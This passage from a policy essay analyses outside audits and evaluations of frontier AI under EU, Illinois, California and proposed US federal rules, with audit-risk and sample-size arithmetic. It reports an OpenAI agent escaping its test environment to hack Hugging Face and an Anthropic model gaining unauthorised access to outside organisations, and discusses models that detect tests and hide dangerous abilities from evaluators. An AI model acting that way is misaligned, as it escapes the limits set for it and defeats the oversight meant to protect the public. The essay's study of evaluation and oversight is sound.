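The Code's signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, but the Act still applies to its models.

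Developers differ in how much they disclose about outside testing. OpenAI named METR and Apollo Research among the external testers in its system card for GPT-5, and Anthropic named Apollo Research in its card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) covers eight models, including these two, and compares developers' disclosures with the Code's rules. Because developers often leave the testers' methods out of system cards, readers may not be able to tell whether the evaluators had the access or time that the Code calls for.

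The Code requires outsiders to evaluate the model, so a review of documents alone, such as METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, would probably not satisfy it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their market access and impose fines, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before that date, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

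The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. More than 30 developers received requests, some of which concerned safety and others copyright and transparency, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

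Two incidents that summer made the requests more urgent. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the AI Office found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and asked for more documents. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said the requests covered external evaluation, security and the monitoring of how people use models. The AI Office's questions and the answers to them are not public.

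A Commission spokesman said in September that the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). But legal experts in Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) question how far the EU's powers extend. The problem is that the Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release, according to a New York Times report that Uuk summarises. Signatories to the Code also agree to manage systemic risks during development, but it's unclear whether the AI Office could fine a company for breaking a promise that goes beyond the Act.

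The EU has amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The package postpones the rules for stand-alone high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and for those built into regulated products to August 2028, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The package also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content showing people without their consent. None of these changes adds an audit of model developers, and the consolidated text of Article 53 shows no amendments.

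### Is the lighter design justified?

The Code requires "state-of-the-art" evaluations, so that the duty becomes more demanding as methods improve. The methods for testing models are still immature, and if the Code had prescribed particular tests in 2025, developers might still be running them now that models solve them easily.

Qualified evaluators are also scarce, so an absolute rule could block a release because none were available. It might encourage developers to hire weak evaluators just to meet the requirement. A detailed public report on a biology test could also help an attacker, and every outsider with deep access to a model adds some risk of theft.

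The record of DSA audits also gives the design some support. Auditors often accepted the platforms' own definitions of open-ended duties, and the Code repeatedly uses open-ended words such as "appropriate" and "adequate". An audit opinion on whether Tarn's safeguards were appropriate might therefore add little.

Critics can reply that the exceptions leave too much to the developer, which decides whether its model resembles a safe one and whether it searched hard enough for an evaluator. The AI Office can challenge these decisions, but it has only a few dozen specialists to cover every developer. The exception for a failed search also gives developers less reason to help fix the shortage of evaluators. If they could not release a model without an external test, they would have more reason to book evaluators early and pay for new capacity. However, evaluators who relied on that money might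 lose their independence.

Nobody outside the company has to check its records, and the arguments about methods and scarce evaluators don't justify this, because they concern only the testing of models. Many of the Code's duties are precise enough for an ordinary auditor to check. She could establish whether Tarn sent its framework to the AI Office within five business days, drew its test samples at random, gave evaluators the access it described and reported every breach it knew of. She would not have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Secrecy is not a strong objection either, because she could report to the AI Office in confidence.

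The AI Office may not be able to do this work itself just by demanding documents, though defenders of the Code could argue that it can. A false or incomplete model report may convince an official, who then has no reason to ask for the logs behind it.

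## What outside checks have American lawmakers chosen?

The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the legislature passed in 2026 as Senate Bill 315, requires an outside auditor to check a developer's compliance every year but doesn't require the auditor to test any models. This is almost the reverse of the EU's arrangement, in which signatories to the GPAI Code agree to let outsiders test their models but don't need an outsider to check their records. California has built a system for recognising AI auditors but doesn't require any developer to hire one. Members of Congress have proposed bills that would go further than either state and override much of the state law.

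### The yearly audit in Illinois

The audit is compulsory for companies that the Illinois General Assembly calls large frontier developers. These companies have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and together with their affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The computing threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. A company that had spent billions on training but had little revenue would be exempt. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

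The auditor examines compliance with Section 10 of the Act. This section contains the duties to write, publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new model, give the state regular summaries of any assessment of risk from internal use, and make only truthful statements about catastrophic risk. The duties to report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections. The auditor would therefore check whether Tarn followed its own incident-response procedure, but not whether it reported the incident to the state within the required 72 hours.

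No state body licenses the auditor. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people who understand the safety of frontier models, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. An accounting firm that hires a few specialists could probably qualify. The audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but American accountants normally use that phrase for audits of accounts, so the auditor would probably turn to their attestation standards. The Act does not specify reasonable or limited assurance, so two developers could publish audits that took very different amounts of work. The DSA prevents this by requiring reasonable assurance.

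The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents that the company has published. Tarn may require her to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These limits protect valuable secrets, but they can make her opinion harder to verify because she may have few copies or notes for a second auditor to review. The access clause covers only materials, so she might have to negotiate if she wanted to interview engineers or watch the release system block an untested model.

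Her report must describe whether Tarn "substantially complied" and explain any "material deviations", a term the Act does not define. It must also assess Tarn's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority. The lead auditor signs the report, which lists who did the work, what methods they used and what kind of information they saw.

Tarn then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Tarn may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify what it removed. State officials also receive the redacted copy, and even on request they are entitled only to a version with redactions. The public in Illinois may therefore learn more than the public in Europe, where developers need not publish any audit. Illinois officials may still learn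 less than the AI Office, which receives safety frameworks unredacted.

A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, while the EU's maximum fine is at least 3%.

### A duty to evaluate inside a duty to audit

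Section 10 requires the framework to describe how the developer approaches "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks" and the effectiveness of its safeguards. It does not list model tests for the auditor to run. Since the developer must comply with its framework, any promise it makes there becomes a legal obligation, and the yearly audit covers it.

Suppose Tarn promises in its framework that an outside laboratory will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and that the laboratory will have at least 20 business days before release and a version of the model that does not refuse requests. For each release, the auditor looks for a contract and a test report. She compares the access dates with the launch date and checks which version the laboratory received. If the laboratory had only nine days, or only the public version, she reports a deviation.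 She does not need to repeat the test or know whether its tasks were good.

The arrangement is much weaker if Tarn promises only to "engage external experts where appropriate", because almost any conduct would fit those words. Tarn might even be able to write that it uses no outside evaluators. The Act requires Tarn to describe its approach, and the public report on each new model must summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", but "not at all" seems to be a possible answer.

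The Illinois and EU rules could fill each other's gaps. A developer subject to both might well use one framework for both. If it copied the Code's terms on evaluators' access and time into that framework, its Illinois auditor would have to check whether it followed them.

### California's auditors

California enacted two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. One of them, Senate Bill 813, defines a "covered AI audit" as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems "necessary for compliance with state law", which makes it a compliance audit (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). The law also creates a category of auditor called an independent verification organisation, which the state designates for its expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing the metrics and methods for doing so. This expertise is closer to an external evaluator's than to an accountant's.

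The definitions are not fully consistent. A verification organisation is defined as an AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits. Yet a later clause lets an organisation register without auditing legal compliance, which probably means that a body that only tests models could receive the designation.

The mismatch seems to result from how legislators amended the bill. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that an early version let private bodies certify AI models, and gave the developer of a certified model a presumption of reasonable care if someone sued over an injury. A later version set up a state commission to develop standards. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records a definition under which a covered audit could also be an assessment against an "advanced safety standard". Amendments on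 24 August removed the commission and the standards. The final law kept the part of the definition that covers compliance, but it also kept the name of an organisation designed for a broader role.

SB 813 does not require any developer to hire a verification organisation or undergo a covered audit. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating these organisations. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Organisations applying for designation must submit the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. Designated organisations report each year on their methods and on any funding changes that could affect their independence.

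The companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, regulates the people who sell audits. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering with the same agency, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). To register, an auditor must list the laws under which it works, any accreditations it holds and the standards it applies, and explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The auditor does not have to pass an examination or show a minimum amount of experience. The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement.

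AB 1405 focuses more on auditors' conduct after they register. Auditors must follow rules on independence and keep their evidence for ten years. Their reports must describe the scope, results and limitations of the audit, including gaps in the evidence or access they received. This would have helped readers of the DSA audits, who often could not tell how much an auditor had tested. But a Californian auditor owes the report only to the client, so the public may never see it. The agency can investigate complaints and remove auditors from the registry, but it passes complaints about licensed accountants to the state's accountancy board. Accountants can also meet most of the reporting and independence rules by following their profession's standards.

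An evaluator who measures what a model can do does not appear to need registration, because that work does not assess compliance controls. It is less clear whether an evaluator who tests safeguards needs it. If a developer commits in its framework to filtering questions about weapons, and state law requires the developer to follow that framework, the filter is arguably a system "necessary for compliance". A red team hired to attack the filter might then be conducting a covered audit.

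### Disclosure in SB 53 and the RAISE Act

According to CalMatters' summary, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act is a similar transparency law. The independent audit is the main feature that distinguishes the Illinois bill from both, according to *A view from DC*, a commentary from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

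Under a disclosure law, readers have only Tarn's word that it kept its published promises, unless an employee speaks out or an official investigates. An auditor could use an SB 53 framework as criteria much as she would an Illinois one, but SB 53 doesn't require companies to hire an auditor. But if a company uses the same framework nationwide, Californians and New Yorkers can learn from its published Illinois audit whether it keeps its promises to them as well.

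Disclosure rules have been easier to pass than stronger ones. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026 by CSIS, a Washington research institute, found that the most demanding state bills had made little progress, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law. But Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that California's two new laws were a first step towards audit requirements and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

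### The objection that no standards exist

Business groups opposed both California bills, arguing that the field is not ready. According to Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that AB 1405 was premature because AI auditing has no objective standards or professional framework for judging auditors. She warned that a registry without clear standards would encourage audits of questionable quality and "breed distrust".

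The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, made a similar case against SB 813. It argued that audit methods still vary with the system, the risk and the purpose, so a state that designates auditors now may favour some methods too early. It also considered the qualifications for auditors too weak, since applicants need no minimum experience, record of comparable work, accreditation or independent validation of their methods. The Alliance would prefer to build on the work of international bodies, one of which has already published more than 20 standards related to AI. In the meantime, it recommends that companies assess their own impacts and manage their own risks, which are first-party checks rather than external assurance.

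Rob Ellerveld, who leads the Transparency Coalition, replied to the committee that businesses could not work without audited financial statements, and that registered auditors could create the same confidence in AI. The comparison only partly answers Bennett, because financial auditors have detailed accounting rules to use as criteria. The laws themselves provide a better answer. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and to disclose which ones they use. SB 813 tasks the working groups with identifying more. Supporters can also argue that standards develop through practice, and that few people will write them for a service that nobody buys.

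The objection carries little weight when the outsider audits precise promises, for which the general attestation standards are enough, but much more when the outsider has to give an opinion on whether a model is too dangerous.

The DSA audits give both sides some support. Auditors at first often adopted their clients' definitions, but they later had official guidelines to use on protecting minors. Starting early seems to have produced some weak audit opinions without preventing better ones. Illinois may have the same experience, since its audits begin on the day California's criteria for verification organisations are due.

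### Proposals in Congress

The leading federal proposals would have an outsider judge whether a developer's safety measures are good enough, which no state requires. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft in June 2026. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), it would have required large developers to hire licensed verification organisations twice a year to check whether the developer complied with the law and whether its framework and safeguards were adequate.

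The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a revised bill introduced in July, separates compliance audits from continuing assessments. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years would need a yearly compliance audit, on terms very close to those of Illinois. This would include heavily funded start-ups whose revenue is too low for the Illinois threshold. Companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation for continuing assessments, with reports at least every six months.

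The bill improves on the Illinois Act in several ways. Auditors would have access to staff and systems as well as materials. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so developers could no longer write all the criteria themselves. The verification organisation would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time.

Its weak point is the test for adequate safeguards, which they pass if the model's expected benefits outweigh its expected catastrophic harm. Suppose an assessor values the benefits of Tarn's model at $20 billion and thinks it could cause $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $10 billion if the chance of disaster is 1%, so the model passes, but $30 billion if the chance is 3%, so it fails. No existing evaluation can reliably distinguish those probabilities, so two competent assessors could easily disagree.

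King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, sees an advantage in keeping detailed technical standards out of the statute, because assessors can then change their methods as models change. Applicants for a licence would have to submit their proposed benchmarks and methods, and could subcontract parts of the work to specialists. Capability evaluations would therefore probably supply much of the evidence, though assessors would judge the company's whole approach to risk.

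Anthropic has put more emphasis on testing. In June it called on Congress to require independent safety tests of the most powerful models (Quartz, 2026). A draft bill the company had been circulating in Congress leaked in October. Under the bill, independent evaluators would check models and report any imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The evaluators would register with the department but would not need a licence.

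Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding checks. Hashim does credit the draft with good provisions on company security and on the risks of automating AI research, which the FRONTIER Act handles less well.

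| | June draft | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of assurance | Compliance audit and adequacy assessment by the same body | Compliance audit; separate adequacy assessment for the largest developers | Evaluation of models and company practices |
| Who may do it | Holders of a federal licence | Any competent independent auditor; licence needed for adequacy assessments | Evaluators who register and certify themselves |
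| Power to block a model | – | Commerce Department can issue a temporary order | A federal court, if the Commerce Department proves its case |

### Would federal law replace the state audits?

All three drafts would pre-empt state laws, so federal law would displace them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the June version limits pre-emption to three years. A September draft from Senate negotiators would also override state AI laws and impose a duty of care on developers, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

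The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own requirements on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois Act as targets. It does not list SB 813 or AB 1405, which might survive because the first is voluntary and the second regulates auditors instead of developers.

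If the bill passed, Illinois would lose its audit, but large developers would still face a federal one. The federal audit would be narrower in one respect, since it would check only whether a developer complied with its own framework, not with the other duties in Section 10. Anthropic's draft would override the same three state laws without giving any federal body the power to raise standards for evaluators later. Anthropic has since told lawmakers that the draft's wording on pre-emption was "not precise enough" and that the company will rewrite it.

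Illinois has prepared less drastically for a federal law. Its emergency management agency must look for federal rules that include third-party audits substantially equivalent to, or stricter than, the state's. If it finds such rules, a developer may comply with them instead. The state laws remain in effect for now. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by September.

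## How much error can an opinion on catastrophic risk allow?

From 2028, auditors in Illinois will have to report whether a large frontier developer "substantially complied" with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The governor signed the act on 6 July 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The word "substantially" implies that some failures are tolerable. Accountants use the concepts of materiality and audit risk to decide how much error they can tolerate. Both work fairly well for checking whether a developer kept its promises, but much less well for judging whether a model could cause a catastrophe.

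### Materiality in financial audits

Under the FRC's *ISA (UK) 320* (2025), the British auditing standard on materiality, an error is material if it, alone or together with other errors, could reasonably influence the economic decisions of people who use the accounts. To set the threshold, auditors often start from a percentage. The standard's examples are 5% of pre-tax profit for a manufacturer and 1% of revenue or expenses for a not-for-profit organisation.

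Suppose a manufacturer earns $40 million before tax, and its auditor sets materiality at 5% of that, or $2 million. If she looked only for errors of that size, she could miss two errors of $1.2 million each, which together overstate the profit by $2.4 million. She therefore plans her tests around a lower figure, called performance materiality. If she sets it at $1 million, she has a good chance of finding both errors.

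The percentage is only a first step in judging whether an error is material. *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), from staff of the US securities regulator, the SEC, rejects the argument that anything under 5% is immaterial, using the example of a company whose errors overstate its profit by 4%. A small error can matter if it turns a loss into a profit, increases managers' bonuses or hides an unlawful transaction. The staff are especially wary of deliberate errors just below the threshold, since managers presumably make them because they think investors would care about the difference.

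### What is material for a frontier developer?

Financial auditors often set the error they will tolerate as a percentage of pre-tax profit, but safety has no equivalent figure. A safety auditor has to consider what each broken promise could have led to. She can't pass Tarn just because it kept 97 promises out of 100, since the three it broke might include the one meant to keep a dangerous model from the public.

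A skipped test is usually material if the untested model is the developer's most capable one, because nobody then knows whether the model needed extra safeguards. This is true even if the model later proves harmless. A skipped test matters less if the model is a smaller version of one that Tarn has already tested.

Whether a late publication is material depends partly on the scope of the opinion. If Tarn publishes a changed framework 12 days late, the delay could justify a qualified opinion on the publication duty alone, but it would hardly change a conclusion about Tarn's overall compliance. However, if the change raised the biology threshold from 60 to 80 and Tarn released a model scoring 70 during those 12 days, the delay would be material to customers. They would have believed that a model with this score had extra safeguards.

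A misjudged threshold could do the most harm, but a compliance auditor would not count it as a deviation, because she judges Tarn by the threshold it set for itself. Outsiders can rarely correct a threshold, because developers seldom explain it. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) examines claims that an outside red team found a model's added help with weapons did not exceed a threshold, and reports that developers almost never publish the test protocol or the reasons for the threshold.

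xAI did publish figures. It would accept a model that answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal benchmark and was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises these limits because xAI did not derive them from an analysis of the risks. The first limit happens to be 5%, like the accountants' rule of thumb, but a 5% error means something very different here. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

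### Ranking deviations by their possible consequences

The Illinois Act defines neither "substantially complied" nor "material deviations", the failures that the auditor has to explain. The European Commission's rules for DSA audits are more helpful. They require the auditor to set a materiality threshold for each duty before she begins, in words or numbers, and to describe it in her report. An Illinois auditor could do the same with a ranking such as this one:

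| Rank | What the deviation could have led to | Example at Tarn | Effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | A dangerous model in use without adequate safeguards, with no other check likely to stop it | Tarn releases its most capable model without the biology test | Material on its own; Tarn did not substantially comply |
| Serious | The same outcome, but only if another check also failed | Tarn tests an early version and releases a later one | Material unless Tarn can show that the other check worked |
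| Minor | Outsiders learn something late or incompletely, with no effect on a safety decision | Tarn publishes an editorial change to its framework late | Not material on its own; the auditor lists it and considers it with the others |

The auditor should rank each deviation by what could have happened given what Tarn's staff knew at the time. Otherwise a company that takes a reckless risk and gets lucky would receive the same opinion as a careful one. She should also rank a deviation higher if staff concealed it, did it on purpose or kept repeating it. This follows the SEC staff's approach to small errors, and the PCAOB similarly tells auditors to consider why a deviation occurred as well as how often.

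The ranking gives Tarn's managers a reason to argue that some other safeguard would have prevented harm, so Tarn should have to prove it with test results or logs. The auditor will probably need an evaluator's help to judge that evidence. Two auditors could still disagree, but about a specific question, such as whether the filter would have blocked the model's answers, rather than about the meaning of "substantially".

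### The audit risk model

Once the auditor has decided which errors matter, she has to limit the chance of missing one. PCAOB's *AS 1101* divides this audit risk into three parts. Inherent risk is the risk that a material error arises in the first place, before considering any controls. Control risk is the risk that the company's internal controls do not prevent or catch it in time. Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's own procedures miss it too. Auditors often multiply them:

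audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose she will accept an audit risk of 5%. She assumes the worst about inherent risk and sets it at 1. She thinks the controls catch about half of all material errors, so control risk is 0.5. Then

detection risk = 0.05 / (1 × 0.5) = 0.10

Her procedures may therefore miss at most 10% of the errors that get past the controls. If the controls were useless, the limit would be 5%. The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, contains the same calculation and splits detection risk between general comparisons of the figures and detailed tests. Under the 10% limit, if her comparisons would miss 30% of errors, her detailed tests may miss a third of those. The PCAOB presents the formula as a planning aid, not a complete mathematical description of an audit.

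The 5% is a share of all audits, so the share of clean opinions that are wrong is higher. In 100 such audits, 50 companies would have a material error in their accounts before the audit. The auditor would find 45 of these errors and miss five. If she raised no false alarms, she would give 55 clean opinions, five of them wrong. An investor holding a clean opinion would therefore face a risk of about 9% that it was wrong.

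Each factor has a rough counterpart in the assessment of a model:

| Factor | In an audit of accounts | For Tarn's model |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent risk | A material error arises | Without safeguards, the model can give meaningful help towards a biological weapon |
| Control risk | Internal controls miss the error | Refusals, filters and monitoring fail to block that help |
| Detection risk | The auditor's procedures miss it | The evaluator's tests miss the failure |

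DSA auditors already have to analyse all three risks for each duty, although the Commission sets no numerical target. For models, the comparison helps with planning, since an evaluator who knows little about the safeguards has to test harder.

An evaluator can even measure part of the control risk. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, recommends running the same tests with a control on and off, then dividing the highest plausible failure rate with the control by the lowest plausible rate without it. Suppose Tarn's model gives harmful answers in 200 of 1,000 attempts without its filter, and in none of 1,000 with it. The highest plausible rate with the filter is about 0.3%, and the lowest without it is about 18%, so the filter lets through at most about 2% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. That is far better than the accountant's 50%, but it applies only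 to the kinds of attack the evaluator tried.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The accountant's 50% is also a judgement, but she can base it on long experience of similar companies and on errors that they later had to correct. Nobody has such a record for catastrophes caused by frontier models. The two incidents of summer 2026, in which AI systems gained access to outside organisations, are evidence that controls can fail, but they don't help much in estimating how often such failures would kill people. The cautious response is to set inherent risk at 1 for any highly capable model, but the overall risk figure then depends entirely on estimates of the safeguards and tests.

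The possible losses are also far larger. In the manufacturer's audit, a 5% chance of missing a $2 million error gives an expected error of $100,000. Illinois counts property damage above $1 billion as catastrophic. For damage of that size, the chance would have to be 1 in 10,000 to keep the expected loss at $100,000. A pandemic could cost thousands of times more. The comparison is crude, because a missed accounting error is not always a loss and a dangerous model doesn't always cause a disaster. Some people would reject the whole calculation. Under *R-BED*, a small expected value never makes an irreversible harm acceptable.

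#### One cause can defeat several checks

Multiplying the factors gives the right answer only if each one is the failure rate among cases that got past the earlier checks. People often use the average failure rate over all cases instead, which is safe only if the checks fail independently. Accountants have long known about this problem. In *Inherent Risk and Control Risk Assessments*, Messier and Austen (2000) asked 124 senior auditors and managers to assess eight cases, and found that their estimates of inherent and control risk rose and fell together. They took this as a sign that auditors recognise the dependence and allow for it, even though the formula leaves it out.

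Suppose Tarn has two filters. The first fails in 10% of attacks and the second in 20%. If the failures are independent, both fail in 2% of attacks. But if every attack that beats the first filter also beats the second, both fail in 10%, five times as often. Without evidence of independence, *R-BED* allows only the conclusion that the joint failure rate is between zero and 10%.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and AI developers could cause one in several ways. Tarn might build both filters from the same underlying model, so that one disguised request gets past both. The biologists who misjudged where novices get stuck might have helped design both the safeguards and the tests. A model that recognises tests could hide an ability from both the developer's staff and the outside evaluator.

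The same problem can affect the 5% target. Assume again that inherent risk is 1 and that the safeguards fail for half of all dangerous models. The evaluator's tests miss 10% of dangerous models on average, but the safeguards also fail for every model the tests miss. Detection risk for the half where the safeguards fail is then 20%, so the overall risk is 10%, twice the target.

Testing more components separately doesn't solve this. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on certifying AI agents, considers a system that fails only when every component fails. Without assumptions about how these failures depend on one another, separate component tests give no better guarantee than testing the whole system from outside.

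### How many clean tests are enough?

Even with independent trials and an honest model, an evaluator needs a great many successes to rule out a rare failure. If a model fails in a share *p* of cases, the chance that *n* independent trials all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To get the upper limit on *p* at 95% confidence, he sets this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 in the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, provided they had treated more than 30 patients. In an example from the PCAOB's sampling standard, an auditor who finds no deviations in 60 items may conclude that the true rate is probably below 5%, which is 3 divided by 60.

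A higher limit on the failure rate is adequate for many internal controls, but ruling out rarer failures takes many more trials. At 95% confidence, an evaluator needs 299 trials without a failure to support a limit of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1%, and about 30,000 for 1 in 10,000. A single failure raises the last figure to about 47,000. If a biologist needs ten minutes to score each answer, 30,000 answers take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. Even a limit of 1 in 10,000 may be too high, because a model that receives a million dangerous requests could answer 100 of them.

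A compliance auditor can often avoid the problem. If Tarn released ten models last year, she can check all ten and know last year's deviation rate without sampling error. The PCAOB expects auditors to examine items individually when the risk of relying on a sample is not justified, and releases of frontier models surely qualify. But ten tests done on time are much weaker evidence about next year. They are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26% when treated as a sample of Tarn's usual behavior.

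Clean results are still useful evidence about common harms. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated how much a clean result on a 520-prompt benchmark should shift the odds between a given harm rate and one half as large. If the higher rate is 1 in 100, the clean result shifts the odds more than a single observed failure would, but if it is 1 in 1,000, the clean result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

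#### If the model behaves differently when tested

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A model that can detect tests breaks both assumptions. It may follow a single policy of behaving well whenever it is tested, in which case 30,000 good answers all result from that policy and do not count as 30,000 independent trials.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that Tarn's model is dangerous and hides it perfectly in tests, and a 90% chance that it is safe. Either kind of model would pass every trial, so a clean result leaves the chance of danger at 10%, whether he runs 30 trials or 30 million. To lower that chance, he needs evidence that would differ between a dangerous model and a safe one, for example from the model's internal workings or from tests that the model cannot distinguish from ordinary use.

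Human attackers cause a milder version of the problem. They keep changing a request until one version works, rather than choosing requests at random from the evaluator's list, so a low average failure rate may give little protection against a patient attacker.

### Ways to respond

Auditors could judge materiality by consequences, as in the ranking above, instead of by percentages. This suits compliance audits because it doesn't require estimating the probability of disaster, and the DSA rules already allow thresholds expressed in words. As in any compliance audit, though, the auditor can say that a skipped test was critical but not whether it would have found anything.

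A regulator could respond to larger losses by lowering the acceptable audit risk in law from 5% to 1 in 10,000, but nobody could honestly claim to have met that target. If control risk stays at 0.5, detection risk can be at most 1 in 5,000. The evaluator would have to show that their methods miss no more than one dangerous model in 5,000, and there are not 5,000 frontier models to check this on.

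Strict statistical certification can also reject safe models. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certifying AI failure rates with Hoeffding's inequality, a very general and cautious formula. Certifying a limit of 1 in 10,000 this way would take about 150 million trials without a failure, instead of 30,000. The paper acknowledges that developers might have to retrain or abandon models that are safe enough, and that there is always some chance that the true failure rate exceeds the certified one.

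Skilled testers may reveal more than a larger number of trials. Kaur supposes, for illustration, that a red team succeeds against 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones. One failed attempt by that team is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts on a passive benchmark for a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000. Those two percentages are hard to know, however. A red team that breaks nearly every model, safe or dangerous, can report a high success rate, but its rare failures reveal little about whether a model is dangerous.

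A margin of safety requires less precise knowledge. If biologists think danger begins at a score of about 40, Tarn could require extra safeguards from 25. Like performance materiality, this margin leaves room for undetected errors. It protects against noisy scores and moderate gains from better elicitation, but the developer will have to add safeguards to some harmless models that don't need them. It gives no protection if the test measures the wrong skill or the model deliberately scores 10.

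Margins can also add up to more caution than intended. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several 3/*n* limits makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5%. An evaluator who multiplies the worst plausible figure for each safeguard may overstate the risk. But if the safeguards share a weakness, multiplying the figures understates the risk, and the evaluator may not know which error is larger.

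The remaining option is to report findings without an overall opinion on safety. The evaluator might write that the model gave no harmful answer in 3,000 trials, which limits the failure rate to 0.1% if the trials were independent, resembled real attacks and did not affect the model's behaviour. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state such assumptions in their conclusions, and want the conclusions to lapse when the assumptions no longer hold. They also think an assessor could rule out serious deception by the developer only at the highest of their four assurance levels, which is not yet feasible. Until it is, an honest report also has to list the facts the evaluator accepted from the company.

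Reporting findings without an opinion seems the best approach to a model's danger, while an opinion with a published ranking of deviations suits the question of whether the developer kept its promises. In Illinois the auditor must give a conclusion on compliance but need not say whether the model is safe. Findings alone are harder for readers to use, because a regulator or company board still has to decide whether the model may be released. They may take "no failures in 3,000 trials" as permission unless the same sentence states the upper limit on the failure rate and the assumptions behind it.

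## Which form of assurance has found real hazards?

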